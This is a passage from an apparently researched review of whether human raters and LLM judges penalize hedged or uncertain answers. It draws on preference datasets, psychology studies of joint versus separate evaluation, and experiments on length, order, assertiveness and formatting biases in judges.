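Mistakes in Gemini's labels could hide part of the effect. One of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand, and where both the researcher and Gemini saw a difference in confidence, they picked the same answer 80% of the time. If Gemini was wrong in the other 20%, and those errors were unrelated to the votes, the true figure for Chatbot Arena would be about 69% instead of 61.5%. But if Gemini tends to see confidence in whichever answer is better, that would make the measured figure too high. The researcher did not label whether answers acknowledged uncertainty,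 so the accuracy of Gemini's labels for that trait is unknown.

MultiPref also allows a rough comparison between people and an LLM judge, because GPT-4-turbo voted on the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues score each trait by multiplying agreement by the share of pairs that differ on the trait, which gives people a score of 0.06 for confidence. Confidence was not among the five traits on which people and GPT-4-turbo differed most. The fifth of these had a gap of 0.06, so the gap for confidence was no larger than that. GPT-4-turbo may therefore have favoured confidence about as much as people did, or up to twice as much. In either case, it was far from always choosing the more confident answer in ordinary pairs.

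### Where voters punish uncertainty and where they don't

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, identified traits from the data instead of starting with a list. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two answers into a handful of features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when length was equal.

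These are the features closest to hedging or certainty. A change of −14 points means the answer with the feature won about 43% of the votes and its rival 57%.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Frames things cautiously, with disclaimers and hypotheticals | −21 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
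| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes its advice depend on the person's circumstances | +1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language instead of direct statements | +3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |

(HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of votes on helpfulness and harmlessness. The Reddit rows compare comments by upvotes, and people wrote those comments.)

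The largest penalty, in Chatbot Arena, corresponds to a *b* of about 0.4. In other datasets, the effect varies in size and even direction. PRISM's raters voted against answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering, but also against answers that asserted definitive opinions. These preferences are compatible, since people discussing abortion or religion with a chatbot may want substance without being told what to think.

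The feature that sounds most like pure hedging comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset focused on safety. The feature's effect is slightly positive but probably indistinguishable from zero, since only seven of the dataset's 16 features reached statistical significance and ten had larger effects than this one.

The descriptions also show that the negative features mix different things together. "Expresses uncertainty instead of answering" describes a reply that never names Nouakchott, and a person who votes against it may simply want an answer. In Chatbot Arena, outright refusals lost 31 points, often because users had asked for something sexual or harmful. Some of the penalty for cautious framing may come from the same frustration at not getting an answer.

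Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might otherwise dominate the votes. Their results therefore concern advice, opinions and creative requests. They show that many people dislike an evasive reply to an open question, but they can't show whether people mind "I think" in front of a correct fact.

### Could a small tilt be noise?

Chance can explain the smallest effects but not the larger ones. In about 2,700 of the Chatbot Arena pairs that Findeis and colleagues studied, one answer acknowledged uncertainty more than the other. The 95% margin of error is therefore around 2 percentage points, so the 41% is clearly below half. The 53% in MultiPref and the 48% in PRISM differ from half by close to their margins of error. In MultiPref, scores from two samples of votes by the same type of rater also differed by up to 0.02, which is larger than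 people's score of 0.01 for acknowledging uncertainty.

Votes can also be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some recorded preferences aren't real preferences. People asked to judge things they have no view about will usually answer anyway, or form an opinion from whatever catches their attention. In two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

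Those were ratings of harm, and rating harm is harder than choosing between a good answer and a bad one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, but they also name routine factual replies as a case where raters may have no real preference. Two correct replies about the capital of Mauritania fit that description.

If raters without a preference choose at random, their votes make an existing bias look smaller. For example, if half of all votes were coin flips, a 9-point overall lead for plain answers would mean an 18-point lead among the other votes. But a rater who looks for any difference and finds only "I think" may choose the plain answer for that reason, even if they care very little about it. Such votes would add up to a consistent lead, even though many of these raters would have chosen a tie.

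Collecting more votes doesn't remove a bias that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about raters who work under lasting strain. If relaxed raters were indifferent between plain and hedged answers, while strained raters chose the plain answer 65% of the time and cast 30% of the votes, plain answers would win 54.5% of votes overall, however many were collected. This happens to match the larger reading of the figure from Zhou and colleagues. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, without measurements, and nobody has shown that strained raters dislike hedges more.

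Raters may also like answers that agree with them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's own views. A user who already believes the capital is Nouakchott could prefer the unhedged reply because it agrees with them more firmly, and the vote would look the same as a preference for confidence.

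### Pairs that differ in one feature

Controlled pairs would settle many of these doubts, and researchers have used them with people to test other features of style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, accidental traces of rewriting were less likely to decide the vote. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair.

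The LLM judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The LLM judges also favoured vague answers much more than people did. So people may not share an LLM judge's stylistic preference, even when it is strong.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. That figure is harder to interpret, because when people are evenly split, a judge with no preference will contradict the majority half the time.

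The study also gives a reason to distrust ordinary votes as a measure of how people judge a single feature. In a sample of 2,500 existing pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon fared worse in the controlled pairs, where it was the main difference between the answers, while list formatting fared better. The apparent mild dislike of hedges in ordinary votes could likewise be stronger, weaker or absent when the answers are otherwise the same.

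Vagueness is the closest of the five features to hedging, but the two are different. The example of a vague answer begins "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition", which expresses no doubt. An answer can also be hedged but specific, such as "I think it is Nouakchott". We therefore can't infer people's reaction to hedged answers from their reaction to vague ones.

None of the studies discussed here showed people two answers that differed only in a hedge and asked which was better. Wu and colleagues changed only the wording of an AI's response, but each participant read one version and reported what they believed. Voters in Chatbot Arena choose between two answers, but those answers differ in much more than wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people choose between controlled pairs, but none of the pairs tested hedging.

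Such a study wouldn't need to be large. With 300 judgements, as many as Bharadwaj and colleagues collected for each feature, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. That is too wide to detect a 52 to 48 split, but easily narrow enough to distinguish a mild preference of 60% from GPT-4o-mini's 99.7%.

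## Does comparing answers side by side make wording count for more?

GPT-4o-mini accepted plain and hedged answers equally often when it saw them one at a time, but chose the plain one almost every time when it saw them in pairs. People's preferences can also change between these two formats. Some psychology findings suggest that comparison makes a hedge matter more, while others suggest that it makes a hedge matter less.

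### Two dictionaries, one with a torn cover

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered more for the torn one. The $4 difference alone is weak evidence (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two formats was highly significant.

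Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number hardly affects someone who sees only that dictionary. It looks small next to a dictionary with twice as many entries. A torn cover, however, is a defect that everyone recognizes without a comparison. When people see the options together, they therefore give more weight to features that are hard to judge alone and less to features that are easy to judge alone.

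In a later experiment, Hsee removed the reversal by making the difficult feature easier to judge. One CD player held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion, while another held 20 discs and had 0.01%. Students who saw only one player offered more if it was the 20-disc one, while students who saw both offered more for the one with less distortion. But when Hsee told students that distortion usually ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%, they offered more for the low-distortion player whether they saw one player or both. A reference answer may help a rater similarly by making the correctness of a single answer easy to judge.

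An experiment by Hsee (1998) is closer to the case of a long, hedged answer. When each person saw only one dinner set, people valued a small, intact set more than a larger one that included a few broken pieces. People who saw both preferred the larger set. The raters who voted 5 to 2 for a long, hedged explanation about pancakes may have behaved like the people who saw both sets. The extra explanation was obvious beside a single sentence, but someone who saw the long answer alone might have noticed mainly its hedges.

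With the dictionaries, comparison seems to have helped people notice something important. But it may not always improve judgement, and Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, leaves open whether either format is reliable.

### Choosing, rating and filling in a number

Hsee's students named a price in both formats, so only the presence of the second option changed. The kind of response also matters. In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choosing with "matching", in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. The most important feature carried more weight in choosing than in matching. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993), Fischer and Hawkins found that its weight in ratings fell between the two.

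If raters of factual answers care most about correctness, it should count for more when they choose between two answers than when they rate each one separately. A correct hedged answer would then be more likely to beat a wrong plain one, but this wouldn't help the hedged answer when both are correct.

Choosing between options can also strengthen a bias. In *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment* (2000), Fox and Levav asked students at Duke University about games against the University of North Carolina (UNC). One group was asked whether Duke was more likely to beat UNC at basketball or at fencing, and 75% chose basketball. A second group was asked whether UNC was more likely to beat Duke at basketball or at fencing. About 75% of this group should have chosen fencing to be consistent with the first, but only 56% did. Most of the students followed basketball and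 knew little about fencing, and both groups chose the familiar sport too often.

Fox and Levav argue that people who are asked which of two events is more likely compare the reasons in favour of each and neglect the reasons against. The bias was weaker when people gave each event its own probability. A rater asked which of two answers is more likely to be right might take a similar shortcut and pick the one that makes the better first impression.

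### Handwriting in exam scripts

Schools and exam boards also ask people to compare texts. In comparative judgement, an assessor chooses the better of two pieces of student work, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. Providers of the method therefore have to ask whether neat presentation sways assessors.

No More Marking's *Comparative Judgement compared with traditional writing assessments* reports that comparative judgement gives broadly similar results to traditional marking. The organisation has used the method on nearly two million pieces of writing. If comparison made assessors go mainly by appearance, the results would probably differ more. However, No More Marking provides the method it is reporting on, and broadly similar results are compatible with a small shift towards neat scripts. The organisation also names handwriting bias as one of two questions it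 has repeatedly encountered.

*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* describes an experiment on four features that may influence assessors when they shouldn't: appearance, handwriting, spelling and grammar, and whether a student left a blank or gave a wrong answer. An experiment like this can show whether handwriting affects people who compare scripts, but researchers would also need people to mark the same scripts one at a time to find out whether comparison increases the effect. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, call the question of which features assessors focus on "perhaps under-explored".

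### Two opposite predictions for a hedge

The dictionaries and CD players involve a trade-off between two features, whereas the answers in a minimal pair differ in only one. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) also discusses that case, using a hypothetical example of two business school applicants who are identical except that one scored 610 on an admission test and the other 590. Evaluators who see both applicants will always favour the one with 610, provided they care about the test and know that higher is better. Evaluators who see only one applicant may rate a 610 about the same as a 590. For example, if they know only that the average score is 500, either score looks good.

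"It is Nouakchott" and "I think it is Nouakchott" are a similar pair. If people find the plain reply even slightly better, nearly all of them should choose it when they see both and have to pick one. If they scored each reply separately, the scores might not differ at all.

The confidence heuristic predicts the opposite. A rater who doesn't know the capital and sees only one reply may use its wording to guess whether it is right. Suppose the rater expects plain replies to be right 80% of the time and hedged ones 50%, and gives each reply 1 point plus 6 times its chance of being right. The plain reply gets 5.8 out of 7 and the hedged one 4.0. A rater who sees both replies can tell that they name the same city and are equally likely to be right, so the rater no longer has this reason to score them 1.8 points apart.

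Comparing answers side by side should therefore weaken a penalty that comes from doubt about correctness and reveal one that comes from taste. A rater with a reference answer has no doubt about correctness in either format, so only taste remains, and it should show up mainly in comparisons. GPT-4o-mini had a reference answer, and its results match this pattern. For people without one, the two effects work against each other, and the experiments so far don't show which is larger.

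### Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites

Tripathi and colleagues tested the effect of format on four LLM judges, a small and a large version each of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as writing, reasoning and mathematics, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in one of three ways, with instructions to leave its facts and its mistakes alone. The researchers counted how often the rewritten answer now won:

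| Rewrite of the losing answer | Verdicts reversed when scored separately | Verdicts reversed in pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordier and more complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More polite and flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

One assertive rewrite changed "There were 15 people" to "It is indisputable that 15 people". EMBER's judges tended to mark down strengtheners like this. Assertive wording may have helped the o3-mini rewrites because they probably read better than answers with a stock phrase inserted, as in EMBER.

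The three kinds of rewrite also had nearly identical effects, although they change the tone in very different directions, so much of the effect may come from having o3-mini rewrite an answer at all. Tripathi and colleagues don't report results for a neutral paraphrase, which would have shown how many verdicts change when the tone stays the same. The table is good evidence that pairwise verdicts were easier to overturn than scores, but weaker evidence that assertiveness in particular overturned them.

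Their second dataset consists of 400 questions that come with formatting rules, such as a required keyword or number of paragraphs. The judges were supposed to consider only whether an answer followed the rules. When both answers did, judges scoring them separately gave them equal scores in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases, depending on the judge. When comparing the answers directly, the same judges called a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties, and they tended to prefer the rewritten answer.

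The answers weren't always as equal as intended. In one printed example, the rules forbid the words "yes" and "no". The assertive version calls the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart", so it breaks a rule that the original follows. For a judge, choosing the assertive version would be a worse mistake than failing to call a tie.

### How much can a seven-point scale hide?

A seven-point scale could produce many ties even if the judge responds to tone. Suppose assertive wording adds 0.12 points to a judge's underlying score, and the judge reports whole numbers. Two equally good answers would then get the same score 88% of the time, which is the average tie rate Tripathi and colleagues found. In a direct comparison, the same judge could choose the assertive answer every time.

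Scoring in whole numbers also makes reversals harder, because an answer that starts one point behind has to gain two points to take the lead. A rewrite worth exactly one point could therefore produce a tie but never a reversal. With a pairwise judge, the same rewrite would reverse the verdict whenever the losing answer had been less than a point behind.

Tripathi and colleagues say they averaged the scores from 1 to 7, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. Two such averages would almost never be exactly equal, so the high tie rates suggest rounding at some stage. The unrounded averages would show whether assertive answers also had a small, steady lead in the scores.

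Rounding can't explain everything, however. In another test, one answer followed all the formatting rules and the other broke one to three of them. Adding assertive wording to the rule-breaking answer made two large judges much less accurate in pairwise comparisons, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules. It hardly affected their accuracy when they scored each answer separately. Rounding can turn a small lead into a tie but can't reverse it, so when the rule-following answer scored higher, it must have been ahead before rounding too. These judges must therefore have given tone less weight, relative to the rules, when scoring answers separately than when comparing them.

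Scores also have problems. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six models that wrote the MT-Bench answers, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the pairwise ranking but much less in the ranking by scores. However, the three lowest-ranked models by scores included GPT-4, which means it ranked below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model. Unless that list contains an error, the ranking by scores was stable but not very accurate.

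### The comparative trap

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better format depends on the answers. They used 319 deliberately misleading pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't, and 1,131 human judgements of ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. They also tested a remedy called PREPAIR. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people:

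| Judge | Misleading pairs: scores | Misleading pairs: comparison | Misleading pairs: PREPAIR | Ordinary pairs: scores | Ordinary pairs: comparison | Ordinary pairs: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

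Comparing answers side by side made every judge less accurate on the misleading pairs, with accuracy falling by 16 points for GPT-3.5-turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o. Jeong and colleagues used unrounded scores for these pairs, so a coarse scale can't explain the difference.

A coarse scale probably explains part of the opposite result on ordinary pairs, where the scores were whole numbers. On another 358 ordinary pairs, with unrounded scores, comparison was still more accurate, but its advantage with GPT-4o as the judge was 3.6 points instead of 17.1. Comparing two answers evidently helps a judge notice real differences as well as superficial ones, much as it helped Hsee's students notice the number of entries.

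The researchers also asked a judge to explain its reasoning, then read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. In Cao and colleagues' terms, these look more like failures of prioritization than of perception. One pair was two headlines for an article about spinach. The judge noted that "Win" in "Spinach It To Win" might seem slightly exaggerated, but still preferred that headline to the one people had chosen.

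PREPAIR has the judge analyse each answer without seeing the other. The judge then receives both analyses and picks a winner. This takes an extra step for each answer, but the analyses can be reused in later comparisons. To test whether the separation matters, Jeong and colleagues also had judges write the same kind of analysis with both answers in view. For GPT-3.5-turbo, this joint analysis raised accuracy on misleading pairs only from 36.1% to 37.6%, while PREPAIR raised it to 54.2%. For GPT-4o, joint analysis worked exactly as well as PREPAIR, so a strong judge may not need the separation.

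It's unclear whether PREPAIR would help with two correct replies about Mauritania. In each of Jeong and colleagues' misleading pairs, one answer is better but the other looks better. The misleading answers look better for many different reasons, and the study doesn't measure assertiveness separately. With "It is Nouakchott" and "I think it is Nouakchott", the judge would presumably find each answer correct when analyzing it on its own, and would still have to choose between them in the final step.

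### People and GPT-3.5 in both formats

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people and GPT-3.5-turbo judge answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model, both one at a time and in pairs. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each item and checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the comparison. Scoring and comparing gave different results in about 60% of cases, for both people and GPT-3.5-turbo.

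Most of that disagreement involves ties. Adding up the cells of their tables gives:

| Result for a pair of answers | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

People picked opposite winners in only about one pair in seven. Some of those reversals must be ordinary disagreement, because different people judged in each format. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between people within the pairwise format, giving half credit if only one side called a tie. By the same rule, agreement between people's scores and people's choices is 63.1%. However, the first figure compares one person with a group of three, while the second compares two groups of three. Two groups should agree more,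 so the format probably does have some effect, but much less than the 60% suggests.

In the abstract's example of how the formats differ, people gave denser answers higher scores when rating them separately but preferred accuracy when comparing them. If that pattern were general, comparison would not always favour surface features. However, two of the printed examples show the opposite. In one, the instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the longer, denser one, and one of them called the other answer "kind of boring". People who scored the answers separately gave the dense one 2 points and the shorter one 4, mostly because the dense one ignored the instructions. In the other example, all three people who compared answers chose a description of a video game series for its detail, while one of the people who scored it gave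 it 2 because it copied the source text.

Bansal and colleagues don't report how often either pattern occurred. The answers people chose and the answers they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. Their data therefore don't show whether comparison generally pushes people towards surface features or away from them.

Scores and side-by-side choices agreed when one answer was clearly better. For example, one answer correctly named Wayne Rooney as Manchester United's all-time top scorer, and the other named someone else. Everyone who compared them chose the first, which scored 7 to the other's 1. The average gap in scores was 1.28 points in pairs where the two formats gave opposite winners, and 1.58 where they gave the same winner. Format may therefore matter most when answers are close in quality, as two correct replies are when they differ only by "I think".

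A preference that appears in only one format can still look like an improvement in the answers. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these picks with a reference model's answers, the reward model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time and the one trained on scores won 39.2%. That advantage disappeared when people scored the answers separately.

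### When the rater can call a tie

The people in this study called a tie in 30.9% of comparisons, although the form labelled that option "Use Sparingly". Tripathi and colleagues' LLM judges called far fewer ties, even though their pairs were supposed to be equal. The people compared ordinary answers, which should give raters more reasons to pick a winner, so people seem more willing to call a tie than those judges were.

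Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie for GPT-3.5-turbo whenever it changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the answers. These ties make up 47.1% of its own 42,000 comparisons. Its prompt allowed only two verdicts, so it could not call two answers equal. A judge that always picked the first answer would get a tie on every pair by this method.

The treatment of ties can change a result considerably. Imagine 100 people who read the two replies about Mauritania. Thirty prefer the plain one, ten prefer the hedged one and sixty don't care:

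| How the study handles the sixty who don't care | Share for the plain reply |
|---|---|
| They call a tie, which counts as half a vote for each reply | 60% |
| They call a tie, and the study leaves ties out | 75% |
| They have to choose and pick at random | 60% |
| They have to choose and use "I think" to decide | 90% |

So the same people could appear to have a mild preference or a very strong one. If a study forces a choice, researchers can't distinguish people who dislike "I think" from people who only needed a way to decide between the replies. They could separate the two groups by allowing ties, then asking people who call a tie which reply they would pick if they had to.

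## Where do people and LLM judges go wrong in the same way?

We lack a direct comparison in which people and LLM judges choose between the same plain and hedged answers, which would settle the matter. But researchers have given both groups the same or similar items to test the influence of other features that shouldn't decide a verdict, such as length, order and formatting. People share some of the LLM judges' biases, but the judges usually show these shared biases more consistently, which can make a mild preference look strong.

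### Long answers, wrong answers and bad grammar

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers had about 100 words and others about 50, and some contained factual errors or mistakes typical of someone learning English. Two LLM judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, and 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in 5,280 pairs, while 20 experts judged a sample of 200. The results are historical because both LLM judges are long out of date, but few later studies cover so many kinds of flaw.

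Wu and Aji report Elo ratings, the scores used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Converting their ratings gives the share of comparisons that each group should award to the first answer, with a tie counting as half:

| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct over short correct | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| Long correct over long with major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
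| Long correct over long with bad grammar | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Long with several minor errors over short correct | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Long with several major errors over short correct | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |

Crowdworkers, experts and both LLM judges all preferred the longer of two correct answers. That is defensible, because the instructions listed the level of detail as something to reward. Crowdworkers and both LLM judges also preferred a long answer with minor errors to a short correct one, which is harder to defend, while the experts split evenly. When the errors were major, only the crowdworkers still favoured the long answer.

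Newer LLM judges no longer agree about length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models, but no people, on 50 pairs in which one answer was mostly a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40 points. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12 points.

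### A stronger preference or a steadier judge?

GPT-4 chose the longer correct answer 90% of the time and the crowdworkers chose it 67% of the time, but GPT-4's preference for length may not have been stronger. The crowdworkers barely distinguished between any of the answers, and raters who click carelessly will show only a weak preference for anything, including correct answers over incorrect ones.

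A model from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, helps to separate the two possibilities. In simplified form, it describes an LLM judge's underlying score for an answer as

$$\text{LLM score} = \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma \times \text{feature}$$

where the feature might be length or formatting. A large β means that the judge magnifies all human preferences equally, as a steadier rater would. A γ other than zero means that the judge gives this feature more or less weight than people do, even after allowing for its steadiness.

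In Wu and Aji's ratings, extra length raised an answer's score by 121 points with crowdworkers and 386 with GPT-4, or 3.2 times as much. Major errors lowered it by 66 points with crowdworkers and 621 with GPT-4, and bad grammar lowered it by 76 and 711, both about 9.4 times as much. If GPT-4 had only applied the crowdworkers' preferences more consistently, extra length would have raised its scores by more than 1,100 points. Relative to its penalties for errors, then, GPT-4 was less swayed by length than the crowdworkers were.

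The experts give a different picture. GPT-4's gaps were 2.9 times theirs for length, 2.3 times for major errors and 13 times for grammar. It balanced length against truth roughly as the experts did, and its real peculiarity was a dislike of bad grammar. (The experts' ratings come from only 200 comparisons, so these ratios are rough.)

LLM judges may also detect surface features more accurately than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how wordy a text was correlated with its actual length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. These ratings don't measure whether anyone liked the longer text. But a judge that always notices a small difference can act on it more consistently than a person who often misses it.

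Maia Polo and colleagues argue that anyone who wants an LLM judge to match people should correct only the part of its preferences that people don't share. Removing a shared preference would make the judge agree with people less. This approach seems right if the aim is to predict human votes, but it would also preserve any of the judge's mistakes that people also make.

### Order, false majorities and irrelevant remarks

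The evidence on answer order is inconsistent. Wu and Aji describe crowdworkers as almost unbiased in their introduction, but in their analysis they report that crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 all notably preferred the first answer, while the experts preferred the second.

In later work, the order of the answers has a small effect on both people and models. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped, and both people and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in either order more than 90% of the time on average. Soumik showed five judges pairs of identical answers, and none favoured either position by more than 4 points.

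Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested cruder influences. Before a comparison, they falsely told the judge that 85% of people preferred one of the answers, or added an irrelevant remark about one of them, such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples". They gave 75 people 750 pairs for each bias and compared the results with those of LLM judges on a larger set from the same pool. People chose the supposedly popular answer in 47% of cases and the answer with the irrelevant remark in 35%. For Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 81% and 78%.

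Koo and colleagues conclude that people are less prone to these biases than LLM judges on average. But Vicuna was a weak model even then. GPT-4, the best judge available, scored 0% on both tests, so people were more easily swayed than it was.

Each LLM judge saw every pair in both orders, so a judge choosing at random would pick the favoured answer both times in 25% of cases. A judge that chose consistently and ignored the false majority would score about 50% if the majority backed the same answer in both orders, and 0% if it backed the other answer after the swap. GPT-4's scores of 0% fit the second arrangement. If people's choices were scored that way too, their 47% shows that the false majority did influence them.

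Koo and colleagues use the same 25% benchmark for order bias. When people saw the same pair of answers in both orders, they chose the same position both times in 20% of cases, which is below the benchmark. But a perfectly consistent person would score 0%, so the 20% may reflect carelessness, a mild order bias or both.

People and LLM judges were both susceptible to authority cues and misinformation in a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026).

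### Choosing between two bad answers

Watts and colleagues compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers and GPT-4 judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers, and all could call a tie. When both answers contained hallucinations (invented or false content), GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, and people did so 53% of the time.

Picking a winner can be right, since one false answer can be much worse than another. The comparison also favours people in two ways. People decided which answers contained hallucinations, so these are cases where people had noticed the problem. And when the three raters gave three different verdicts, Watts and colleagues recorded a tie, even though two of them had each picked a winner.

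GPT-4 may have picked a winner between false answers because it didn't detect that they were false, rather than because it avoids ties. It often missed hallucinations when it scored answers one at a time. In PolyJudge-Uncertain, GPT-4o-mini had a reference answer and called a tie in 89% of the pairs where both answers were wrong. A judge that detects that both answers are wrong may therefore behave more like the people in this study.

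Some LLM judges are also reluctant to call ties in ordinary comparisons. In Soumik's test on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, 24% of the human verdicts were ties. Four of the five LLM judges called ties only 3% to 4% of the time, while the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, also called ties 24% of the time. A judge that avoids ties has to choose between equally good answers on some basis, and wording, including how assertive it is, may be the only difference between them.

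After reading some of the cases, Watts and colleagues also thought that GPT-4 was more easily misled by hallucinations that sounded confident. They give no count, so this is more a hypothesis to test than a finding.

### Formatting: 57% of two people

Soumik also compared people with LLM judges on formatted text. Each pair had the same content, once as plain prose and once in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points. For each of 30 pairs, two people, one of them Soumik, chose the version they would rather read. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

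Four of the five judges therefore favoured markdown by 17 to 40 percentage points more than the two people did. These gaps depend on how we treat ties, because the judges could call them and the people didn't. Llama chose plain prose in only 3% of pairs and called a tie in the others where it didn't choose markdown. Without ties, Llama chose markdown 96% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same rate as the people.

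Soumik calls this a bias that human readers don't share, but two readers are too few to establish that. Bharadwaj and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about lists. The models in their study favoured lists in 89.5% of cases, but the reward models preferred lists no more strongly than people did.

Differences between the studies might explain this. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the majority of three votes, which exaggerates a preference. If each person picks the list 75% of the time, the majority picks it 84% of the time. Their questions were also only one sentence long, and many probably suited a list. In Soumik's larger set of pairs, the judges' preference for markdown was also strongest in mathematics and factual questions and weakest in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. So people may well share the preference for formatting when it makes an answer easier to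 use.

Human judges saw the headings and bullet points on a screen, while an LLM judge receives them as symbols such as asterisks. Even when both prefer markdown, they can't be responding to quite the same thing.

### A label that influenced people more than models

Nahar and colleagues found a bias that mainly affects people. In January 2026, they had 505 participants each rate the logic of 32 online comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Participants saw the same comments either without a label or with one attributing them to a human, an AI, a human with AI help, or an AI with human help.

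Participants rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average when they had no label, 3.35 when they were labeled "written by human", and 3.37 when they were labeled "human with AI assistance". Labels that put the AI first made little difference (2.53 and 2.59), and none of the labels had much effect on ratings of sound comments. Participants who saw either of the two labels that raised ratings also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

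GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a comment about the same rating whatever its label. People distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones better than the models did, but only when the comments had no label. Without labels, participants rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones, compared with 1.2 for Gemini and 0.7 for each of the other two models.

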